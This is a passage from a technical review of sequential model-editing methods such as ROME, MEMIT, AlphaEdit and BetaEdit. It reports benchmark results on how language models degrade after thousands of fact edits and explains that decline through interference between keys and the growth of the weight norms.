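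The study doesn't discuss ROME's coding error, so the error may have affected its results. But it is unlikely to explain them, because zsRE questions rarely begin with the subject, and disabling edits should therefore be rare.

*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the decline was gradual at first and then accelerated. The researchers applied zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B one at a time and tested it on four tasks, including summarisation and mathematics. With both ROME and MEMIT, scores were fairly stable for the first 50 edits. They fell on every task beyond 100 edits, and with MEMIT they were already close to zero by about the 100th.

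The same model deteriorated sooner when Ma and colleagues used ROME to change the definitions of concepts instead of facts about particular subjects. These are some of the results, in per cent except for summarisation, which is scored by word overlap with a reference summary:

| Edits so far | Summarisation | Factual questions | Inference | Efficacy, all edits so far | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
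| 20 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 24.7 | 49.2 | 35.7 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 55.4 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 5.3 |

The inference task has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get half the questions right. The score of 0.7% after 50 edits suggests that the model had almost stopped giving either answer. But it still returned more than half of the new definitions.

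### Ten thousand edits and more

More recent studies run much longer series. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into each model in 100 updates of 100 facts. They used EMMET in place of ROME, which can't handle batches. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to write 20,877 CounterFact facts one at a time. Both tested all the edits at the end:

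| Model | Method | Edits per update | Total edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 100 | 10,000 | 94.0 | 79.9 | 57.9 | 517.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | EMMET | 100 | 10,000 | 79.3 | 67.5 | 52.4 | 570.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 100 | 10,000 | 81.0 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 442.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | EMMET | 100 | 10,000 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 55.8 | 569.2 |
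| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 100 | 10,000 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | EMMET | 100 | 10,000 | 85.0 | 75.1 | 49.1 | 567.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 1 | 20,877 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.4 | 496.4 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1 | 20,877 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 510.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 1 | 20,877 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 524.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 1 | 20,877 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 244.2 |

In the last four rows, efficacy and generalisation are the same, and efficacy and specificity add up to about 100. This would happen if the model ranked the two objects in the same order whatever the prompt was about. A model that always prefers Glasgow to Ankara passes the efficacy test for Gazi University and fails the specificity test on all its neighbours, while a model that always prefers Ankara does the reverse. An efficacy of 50% in these rows therefore doesn't mean that half the edits survived. After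 20,877 single edits, the subject of the prompt apparently no longer affects which of the two answers the model prefers. Llama-3-8B was almost in that state after 10,000 edits in batches.

The zsRE results confirm this, because an answer on zsRE counts as right only if it is the model's top prediction. After 19,086 single edits with MEMIT, the same four models answered between 0% and 2% of the edited questions correctly. Before any edits, they answered 23% to 36% correctly.

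A text that endlessly repeats a phrase of $n$ different words has a fluency score of $100 \log_2 n$. Llama-2-7B's score of 443 after the MEMIT edits is what a repeated phrase of about 22 words would get. Llama-3-8B's 373 corresponds to 13 words, and its 244 after single edits corresponds to five or six. These scores are averages, so some texts were probably better and others worse. The unedited Llama-3-8B scored 569 in Liu and colleagues' test.

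EMMET, by contrast, kept fluency close to 570 in all three models, but it damaged neighbouring facts at least as much as MEMIT did. After EMMET's edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new object a higher probability than the right answer for about half of all neighbours.

Neither study tested generated text beyond scoring its repetition and vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues measured general ability with six tasks of 100 questions each, all with a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of task and found that MEMIT reduced Llama-3-8B's scores to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. These results don't show how a summary or an explanation from one of these models would read after 500 or 5,000 edits.

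### The choice of facts

The same procedure can give opposite results on different facts. After 10,000 zsRE edits in batches of 100, MEMIT's efficacy on Llama-3-8B was 96.5% and its generalisation 90.3%, but it scored at chance on CounterFact. One likely reason is that zsRE's facts are true and easier for a model to learn. Using true facts only delays the decline, though, because the same model scored about 1% after the single zsRE edits.

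MEMIT failed sooner on two smaller collections. Liu and colleagues applied two separate series of edits to Llama-3-8B, 306 from a set of biographies and 1,266 from a set of recent facts. After each series, the model gave none of the new answers, whereas after 300 CounterFact edits its overall score was still 85.9. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because CounterFact compares only two answers and a model can pass without ever producing the new one.

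The order of the edits matters as well. Liu and colleagues took the first 4,000 CounterFact facts and ranked them by difficulty, judged by the size of the value that MEMIT would write for each into the original model. They then edited Llama-3-8B in three different orders:

| Order | Overall score after 300 edits | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.9 | 50.6 |
| Easiest first | 84.9 | 50.5 |
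| Hardest first | 51.5 | 50.4 |

Putting the hard facts first made the collapse happen hundreds of edits earlier, but by the 1,000th edit all three models were at chance level. The number of edits before collapse in one series, tested in one order, is therefore only a rough guide to how many edits a model can take.

Someone maintaining a model would edit in true, recent facts in the order they change. *WikiBigEdit* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this situation, built from the changes between successive snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts. The benchmark contains more than 500,000 question-answer pairs, whereas earlier ones built from Wikidata had around 20,000. It also tests rephrased questions, unrelated facts and questions that need more than one fact.

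Liu and colleagues used the benchmark to test ENCORE and LyapLock, two later editors that are sturdier than plain MEMIT and designed to withstand long series of edits. With edits applied one at a time, ENCORE collapsed after about 25,000. After 32,541 edits, about a fifteenth of the benchmark, the model edited with ENCORE answered only 4.8% of the edited questions correctly. The one edited with LyapLock answered 62.6% correctly, but only 29.2% of the questions about facts that should have stayed the same.

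### What fails first

Specificity declines first. In *Model Editing at Scale*, it fell throughout every series of edits with both ROME and MEMIT, while new edits were still working.

The model next loses earlier edits and the ability to do general tasks, in an order that varies. Under MEMIT, GPT-J lost some earlier edits while its scores on the yes-or-no tasks held up. Llama-2-7B, edited with new definitions, could hardly do any of Ma and colleagues' language tasks while it still had more than half of its edits. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model can choose between "yes" and "no" long after it can no longer write a summary.

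Accuracy also falls on questions that combine an edited fact with another fact. On a set of such questions, Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 14.5% after 100 MEMIT edits, under 5% after 200 and zero after 3,000. The starting level is low, but some of the questions could still be answered after 3,000 edits, since AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT, reached 17.5% at that point when combined with their repair.

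Fluency doesn't always decline at the same point in this order. With EMMET, Llama-3-8B still had a fluency of 567 when its specificity had fallen to chance. With MEMIT, Llama-2-7B's fluency had fallen to 443 while its efficacy was still 81%. The second case is more dangerous for anyone who uses an edited model to write, because the model would seem mostly fine to someone who checked only the edited facts.

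This order combines results from different models and editors. None of these studies reports specificity, retention of earlier edits, task performance and fluency at the same points in a single series of edits.

### Do larger or newer models last longer?

For MEMIT with one edit per update, the published figures point the other way:

| Model | Parameters | Facts | Point of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
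| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | CounterFact | Abrupt forgetting at about 4,000 edits | Gupta and colleagues |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | CounterFact | Abrupt forgetting at about 1,400 edits | Gupta and colleagues |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | CounterFact | Overall score of 60 or less by 1,600 edits | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | zsRE | Tasks close to zero by 100 edits | Ma and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | CounterFact | Overall score of 60 or less by 400 edits | Liu and colleagues |

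The two results for GPT-J agree well, considering that different groups used different criteria. Ma and colleagues also compared models directly and found that, after 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL did about as well on their tasks as before, while Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B scored close to zero. They conclude that editing damages larger models more.

The evidence for an effect of size is weak, though. These models also differ in age, architecture, training data and editing settings, and none of these studies compared a small and a large model from the same family. The ranking of the models also varies between tests. With EMMET in batches of 100, GPT-2 XL had the lowest overall score of the three models on CounterFact, and with MEMIT on zsRE it had the lowest efficacy, 74.6% against 96.5% for Llama-3-8B. The figures do show that being newer doesn't protect a model, but they cover only models of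 up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

### Edits per update

A model can take more edits before it fails when they are made in batches rather than one at a time. GPT-2 XL collapsed after about 4,000 single edits with MEMIT, but its efficacy was still 94% after 10,000 edits in batches of 100. Llama-2-7B lost its general abilities within a few hundred single edits, but its efficacy was still 81% after 10,000 batched edits.

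The damage depends on the size of each update as well as the number of updates. Llama-3-8B was at chance level after 100 updates of 100 CounterFact edits each, but still scored 85.9 after 300 updates of one edit each. An update with a large batch of edits evidently does more damage than an update with a single edit, even if it does less damage per edit.

These comparisons mix results from different groups. Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner one, although only for an editor with their own repair. They wrote 10,000 zsRE facts into each model, either one at a time or 500 at a time, and measured efficacy at the end:

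| Model | One at a time | 500 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 72.4 | 97.1 |
| GPT-J | 92.7 | 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.2 | 98.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8 | 93.7 |

Editing in batches helped every model, but it helped Llama-3-8B only slightly. On CounterFact, batching made almost no difference to that model's efficacy, and changed its specificity by less than two points and its fluency by less than ten.

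Gu and colleagues found that even in a single MEMIT update, scores on most of the general tasks fell as the number of facts in the batch grew.

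## Interference: how an edit reaches inputs it was not meant for

A long series of edits damages facts and abilities that none of the edits concern. The formula for a single edit already contains the reason. As the derivation of ROME showed, an edit about the Space Needle also adds a share of its residual to the layer's output for any other key $k'$:

$$\alpha(k') = \frac{k'^T C^{-1} k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

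This share is zero only if $k'$ is orthogonal to $C^{-1}k_*$. It can also be negative, in which case the edit moves the output in the opposite direction. For a single fact, MEMIT multiplies the whole change by $s/(1+s)$, which reduces the interference and the intended edit by the same factor.

The same algebra gives the typical size of these shares. If $C$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary text, then the mean of $\alpha^2$ over that text is $1/(k_*^T C^{-1} k_*)$. For an average key, the denominator equals the number of entries in the key. An edit to such a key therefore has a root-mean-square share of $1/\sqrt{6400}$, or 1.25%, in GPT-2 XL and 0.8% in GPT-J. The share is lower for subjects whose keys point in rare directions. ROME minimises the mean of $\alpha^2$, so no other change to $W$ that writes the new value exactly could have a lower root-mean-square share.

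A typical token receives one per cent of an edit, which is usually harmless when there is only one edit. But a few keys can receive far more than the average, and the interference from thousands of edits adds up.

### Three keys in two dimensions

In the store with two landmarks, ROME could change the Space Needle's value without affecting the Eiffel Tower's. Now add a third landmark with the key $(0, 1)$ to the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The covariance and its inverse become

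$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.82 & -0.24 \\ -0.24 & 0.68 \end{pmatrix}$$

so $C^{-1}k_* = (0.82, -0.24)$ and the denominator is 0.82. Editing the Space Needle shifts the Eiffel Tower's value by $(0.6 \times 0.82 - 0.8 \times 0.24)/0.82$, or 37% of the residual, and the third landmark's value by $-0.24/0.82$, or −29%.

A different formula wouldn't avoid this. To write the new value exactly, an edit has to multiply the residual by a row of the form $(1, t)$. The Eiffel Tower then receives $0.6 + 0.8t$ of the edit and the third landmark receives $t$, and no value of $t$ makes both zero:

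| Row | Eiffel Tower | Third landmark | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 0)$ | 60% | 0% | 0.36 |
| $(1,\ -0.75)$ | 0% | −75% | 0.56 |
| $(1,\ -0.29)$, ROME's choice | 37% | −29% | 0.22 |

When there are more keys than dimensions, least squares minimizes the total interference but cannot remove it. Least squares also disturbs two landmarks, while the plain row $(1, 0)$ would disturb only one.

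### How far keys overlap in real models

Neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction that is nearly orthogonal to the others, which is called superposition. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, argue that superposition is the fundamental reason why long series of edits fail. They took 128 CounterFact facts that eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B, all complete correctly, and calculated $\alpha$ for every pair of subjects at every layer.

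Every layer of every model had shares that differed from zero. Most were very close to zero, positive and negative ones balanced out, and a few were large. After $n$ edits, the change in the value for a key $k'$ is the sum of what each edit leaked to it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(k')\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the residual of edit $i$. Hu and colleagues expect this sum to grow linearly and without limit. Their own data point to slower growth, at least at first. If the shares are as often negative as positive and the residuals point in unrelated directions, the sum grows only with the square root of $n$. At 1.25% per edit, 10,000 edits would then shift a typical value in GPT-2 XL by about 125% of one residual. That is still a large change at every token.

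The study's most striking examples come from layer 0 of GPT-J, where seven pairs of facts had a share of 1.00 and no other pair exceeded 0.13. One of the seven is the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and another is Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model treats closely related facts as one, but a simpler explanation is spelling, since the two names in each pair end in the same letters. Because GPT-J runs attention and the MLP layer in parallel, a key at layer 0 depends only on the token itself. Two names with the same last token therefore have identical keys there, whatever they refer to. Editing methods change GPT-J at layers 3 to 8, where keys also reflect the rest of the name, so these examples exaggerate the overlap that affects real edits.

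Hu and colleagues also report that overlap falls as models grow. They compared eight models from three families and found that the distribution of shares generally had higher kurtosis in larger models, meaning a sharper peak at zero and relatively heavier tails. But kurtosis would stay the same if every share doubled, so higher kurtosis doesn't show that the shares are smaller. A better reason to expect less interference in larger models is that their keys are longer, which lowers the typical share.

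Less overlap has not made larger models last longer. With MEMIT, GPT-2 XL withstood more single edits than GPT-J or the Llama models. The Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than the GPT-2 and Pythia models. Hu and colleagues read this as stronger overlap, which would fit the Llama-2 models' early failure. But something besides the overlap in the original model must also contribute to the decline.

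### When an edit distorts related facts

The formula describes the output of one layer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* examined what happens after that layer, using a small model whose facts have a known structure. The researchers arranged 2,048 invented entities in three circles, each in a different random order. Each fact names the entity one to four steps from another, clockwise or counterclockwise, in one of the circles, for example "two steps clockwise from entity 8 in circle III". A two-layer transformer trained on these facts recalled 94% to 99% of them. For a given relation, its hidden states for the entities formed a ring in the circle's order.

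The researchers then edited single facts. Some edits corrected a mistake the model had made, and others replaced a correct answer with an entity one to four steps away from it. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on facts from a circle that the editing method neither changed nor tried to protect:

| Method | Correction | One step away | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
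|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |

The edited circle fared about as badly under ROME. To measure the distortion, the researchers computed the distances between all pairs of entities' hidden states before the edit ($D$) and after it ($D_*$):

$$R = \frac{\left\|D_* - D\right\|}{\left\|D\right\|}$$

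With ROME, $R$ averaged 1.8 for changes of one step and 27.9 for changes of four. Among corrections, the edits that distorted the ring the most also reduced accuracy the most, and distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation ($r^2 = 0.905$). If $R$ is a plain ratio, "shattering" is a slightly misleading name for the larger values, because rearranging the entities on the ring can't alone raise $R$ above 2. An $R$ of 27.9 would mean that the edit also pushed the hidden states much further apart.

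The interference formula may explain the effect of distance. The shares $\alpha$ depend only on the keys, so a more distant target doesn't change which inputs the edit reaches. But it probably requires a larger residual, and every other key then receives its share of that larger residual. On this reading, the same interference both distorts the ring and lowers accuracy. The researchers see the distortion as a likely cause of the lost accuracy but don't claim to have proved it.

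The small model is also an extreme case because its hidden states have only 24 entries. If its MLP layers expand them to four times that length, as GPT-2's do, the typical share is about 10%, eight times that of GPT-2 XL.

The effect was milder in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a full-sized model that also represents the months of the year as a ring. The researchers used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about months, such as that August comes eight months after January, with answers one, two or three months too early. As the error grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's accuracy on a general reasoning benchmark gradually fell. In another test, they used ROME on GPT-2 XL to move 25 European cities to other countries. Moving a city to the country furthest from it in the model's representation caused only 15% more distortion on average than moving it to the closest one.

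### Editing only in unused directions

If interference comes from shared directions, an editor could write only in directions that nothing else uses. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this idea. Suppose the store of landmarks has a third dimension in which all three stored keys are zero, and the edit prompt produces the key $(1, 0, 0.5)$ for the Space Needle. Multiplying the residual by the row $(0, 0, 2)$ gives an update that makes the full change to the value for that key and leaves the values for the three stored keys unchanged.

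To find such directions in a real model, AlphaEdit takes $K_0$, a matrix of 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia, and calculates the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$. An eigenvalue measures how much the sampled keys use the direction of its eigenvector. The eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero span the null space, the set of directions that no sampled key uses. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{U}$, the projection

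$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$$

removes everything outside the null space. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any change of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The output for every sampled key is therefore unchanged, however large $\Delta$ is. With this guarantee, MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old keys seems unnecessary, and AlphaEdit drops it. The update becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{Alpha}} = R K_1^T P\left(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I\right)^{-1}$$

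where $R$ again contains the residuals, $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, and the identity matrix $I$ keeps the change small.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of three models, in batches of 100:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635.2 | 24.1 |
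| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622.5 | 32.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 621.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 618.5 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 | 477.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 | 597.9 | 39.4 |

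AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on every measure. On six language tasks, Llama-3-8B performed as well after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits as it had before. With the other methods, its scores had fallen close to zero by about 2,000 edits.

Fang and colleagues also recorded the models' hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts, before editing and after 2,000 edits, and plotted them in two dimensions. With AlphaEdit, the two sets of points nearly coincided in all three models, while with the other methods they moved apart. This is good evidence that AlphaEdit does not cause a general drift in the hidden states. But the comparison can miss changes to individual facts, since the points for two prompts could swap places without changing the overall distribution.

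### A null space that leaks

The guarantee depends on the sampled keys leaving some directions completely unused, and in practice they don't. The key covariance $K_0K_0^T$ normally has an inverse, so its null space contains only the zero vector. Fang and colleagues mention in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as part of the null space. *EvoEdit* (2025), a later method that updates the null space as edits accumulate, also calls its projector approximate, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only for an exact null space.

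With a cut-off $\varepsilon$, a weaker guarantee remains:

$$\left\|\Delta P K_0\right\|^2 \le \varepsilon \left\|\Delta P\right\|^2$$

The leak is small as long as the change to the weights is small. AlphaEdit does not penalize the leak itself, so nothing else limits it as the changes add up.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how far the outputs for sampled keys moved during 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. Under AlphaEdit, this movement kept growing and was often larger than under MEMIT, which AlphaEdit was meant to improve on. The paper's method, also called BetaEdit, keeps AlphaEdit's projection but restores MEMIT's penalty for changing those outputs. It also recalculates the projection about every 1,000 edits to cover the keys of earlier edits.

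They compared the methods on CounterFact edits made one at a time, with all three methods also protecting the keys of earlier edits. Efficacy here is the percentage of edits for which the new answer is the model's top prediction:

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 90.3 |
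| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

When both methods protected earlier edits, MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit on two of the three models. Much of AlphaEdit's original advantage may therefore have come from that protection, or from the term that keeps changes small, rather than from the projection. *FisherEdit* (2026) also raises the question of which part of AlphaEdit does the preserving.

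Removing the restored penalty from BetaEdit reduced its efficacy on Llama-3-8B to zero by 5,000 edits. The model's score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, was then 10.0, compared with 59.0 for the full method. The score is F1 averaged over the possible answers, so a model that gives the same letter to every four-option question would get almost exactly 10. The edited model's answers therefore probably no longer depended on the questions.

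Liu and colleagues also show that the results depend heavily on which keys an editor uses. When they wrote the new facts at the last token of the prompt, often a word like "is", efficacy on Llama-3-8B was only 54.7% after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% at the subject's last token. After 2,000 such edits, the model was useless. Different prompts produce similar keys at a word like "is", so each edit affects nearly all the others.

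### Reproducing AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original experiments with the released code. After 2,000 edits, they obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity as Fang and colleagues, but their scores for free text did not match. Llama-3-8B had a fluency of 569.5 instead of the original 622.5, and a consistency of 3.4 instead of 32.4.

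Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the difference to the function that generates text, which can misalign prompts of different lengths when it processes them together. When they replaced it with a standard function, the unedited models produced normal text, but the edited ones still produced incoherent text. They could not determine whether the editing or a remaining fault in the code caused this. Their scores for the unedited Llama-3-8B, 568.7 and 3.6, are almost identical to the implausible ones in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, so the same fault may have affected that study's fluency scores.

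AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where its efficacy was 48.9% and 45.3%, compared with 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because that model's answers were close to random in this test even before editing. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the hidden state, and the editing formulas leave out this step.

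In longer series of edits, Llama-3-8B's F1 score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by the 10,000th edit. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after the 5,000th edit. The model also got worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe.

The results for GPT-J are harder to believe. Efficacy was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000, but further edits about other subjects should not restore thousands of lost ones. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% on GPT-J after 5,000 edits with a stricter test, so the 48.3% figure is probably an error. In both studies, AlphaEdit's protection fails on Llama-3-8B before 10,000 edits.

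### Does a sample of ordinary text cover what needs protecting?

Premise 2 is that keys sampled from ordinary text represent everything an edit must preserve. If the null space were exact, any remaining damage would have to come from keys outside the sample, which would count against the premise. Because the null space is only approximate, edits also change the outputs for sampled keys, and those changes could be causing the damage too.

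The pattern of damage still suggests a gap in the sample. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama-3-8B's specificity had fallen from 89.5% to 67.9%, although its performance on general tasks held steady through 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the drop. BetaEdit, which controls the leak, shows the same contrast. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B still scored 57.4 on MMLU, but its accuracy on a strict test of neighbouring facts had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%.

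General tasks consist mostly of common words, whose keys appear many times in the sample. A neighbour such as the Turkish Red Crescent may not appear in it at all. A larger sample would help only a little, because a rare name would still contribute almost nothing to $C$. The sample helps somewhat with such names, since Liu and colleagues could raise specificity by increasing the penalty on the sampled keys, though this reduced efficacy. But Premise 2 is a much better approximation for everyday language than for facts about subjects that resemble the edited one.

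## Growing weights: how edited layers come to dominate the output

An edit disturbs other inputs in proportion to its residual, which depends on the value the editor writes. ROME and MEMIT both set larger target values than most facts need, and over a long series of edits, the values and the weights make each other larger.

### Overconfident targets

The search for a value usually continues after the model already prefers the new object. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta and colleagues measured the result on 1,000 CounterFact facts, with one fact per update. The first column gives the average probability of the true answer in the unedited model, and the others give the probability of the new object after the edit:

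| Model | Before editing | MEMIT | EMMET | MEMIT, early stopping | EMMET, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

EMMET's probabilities are probably higher because, unlike MEMIT, it delivers the whole value.

Near-certainty takes a large value vector because, under the softmax function, a token's score relative to all the others is the logarithm of its odds. An object that starts at a probability of 0.1% has to gain 6.9 points to reach 50% and 11.5 points to reach 99%. If the score rose in proportion to the length of the change in the value vector, the 99% edit would need a change 1.7 times as long as the 50% edit. ROME's disturbance of old keys grows with the square of that length, so it would be 2.8 times as large. Later layers don't respond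 this simply, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Gupta and colleagues therefore end the search once the new object is the most likely next token after every one of the random openings, or a step or two later. This early stopping also shortens the time per edit by 39% to 76%. Compared with facts the model learned in training, the new facts end up only slightly more certain with EMMET and less certain with MEMIT.

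### How much the weights grow

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, MEMIT had increased the weight norms of the matrices it edits to more than ten times their original values. The same edits with AlphaEdit doubled the norms. The norms of neighbouring layers, which neither method edits, did not change. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, every update increased the norm of the matrix it edited. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same steady growth for every editing method tested, and for fine-tuning confined to a few matrices.

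Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, measured a far larger increase in layer 3 of GPT-J under MEMIT:

| Edits | Weight norm | Sum of absolute entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 | 688,000 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 1,370,000 |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 1,750,000 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 2,290,000 |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 2,510,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 3,920,000 |

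The norm rose about 200-fold, but the sum of absolute entries rose less than sixfold, so a few entries must account for most of the growth. If those entries were all the same size, they would make up about 0.05% of the matrix.

### A feedback loop

In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu and colleagues explain the growth with a short formula. They first simplify ROME's update by setting $C = I$, which removes the protection for common directions. If edit $n$ replaces the value $v_{\text{old}}$ with $v_{\text{new}}$ for the key $k$, then

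$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of the squared lengths of its outputs for any full set of perpendicular unit input vectors. If one of these vectors points along $k$, the edit changes the output for that vector from $v_{\text{old}}/\|k\|$ to $v_{\text{new}}/\|k\|$ and leaves the other outputs unchanged.

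The weights therefore grow whenever the new value is longer than the old one. It usually is, because adding a vector in an unrelated direction to the old value makes it longer. This growth is self-reinforcing because larger weights produce larger values. The old value, $Wk$, grows with $W$, and the new value is the old one plus a change. MEMIT also caps that change at a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length, so a longer hidden state permits a longer change.

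Liu and colleagues measured both values at several points in a series of edits. The average squared lengths rose roughly in a straight line with $\|W\|^2$, and the line for new values was steeper. If the slopes are $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$, and $\kappa_k$ is the average of $1/\|k\|^2$, each edit multiplies the squared norm, apart from a constant, by

$$R = 1 + \kappa_k\left(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}\right)$$

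Since $R$ is greater than 1, the growth is exponential. In Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the logarithm of the weight norm did rise almost linearly with the number of edits.

With the real covariance, the same formula holds for $WC^{1/2}$ in place of $W$ and $C^{-1/2}k$ in place of $k$. That version says more about text, because

$$\left\|WC^{1/2}\right\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(WCW^T\right) = \mathbb{E}\left\|Wk\right\|^2$$

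if $C$ is an average over sampled keys. The growing quantity is the mean squared length of what the layer adds to the hidden state in ordinary text. Each edit raises it by $(\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2)/(k^T C^{-1} k)$, and for an average key in GPT-J the denominator is 16,384.

Suppose each new value's squared length exceeds the old one's by ten times the layer's mean squared output. After 10,000 edits, the layer's outputs would be 2.7 times as long if this excess stayed at its initial size, and 21 times as long if it grew along with the outputs.

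The formula is exact for ROME, but the experiments used MEMIT, which writes only part of each value and edits several layers. The GPT-J figures from Zhang and colleagues also don't look exponential, since the norm rose 53-fold in the first 2,000 edits and less than fourfold in the next 8,000. The feedback loop may describe growth before collapse better than growth after it, or growth may follow a different pattern when edits arrive in batches.

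### From large weights to bad text

Every layer adds its output to one running sum, so a layer with very long outputs outweighs the rest. Suppose the edited layers together contribute one vector, and the rest of the model contributes another of equal length at right angles to it. The sum then lies 45 degrees from the edited layers' vector. If that vector becomes ten times as long, the angle shrinks to less than six degrees. Later layers rescale the sum to a standard size before using it, so the other vector shrinks to about a tenth of that size.

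Gupta and colleagues checked this on 30,000 Wikipedia passages. For each passage, they measured the length of the vector that each attention and MLP component of Llama-3-8B contributed, and divided it by the sum of those lengths. Before editing, the layer 8 MLP's share was 1%. After 10,000 edits, it was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and the five layers that MEMIT edits had a combined share of 85%.

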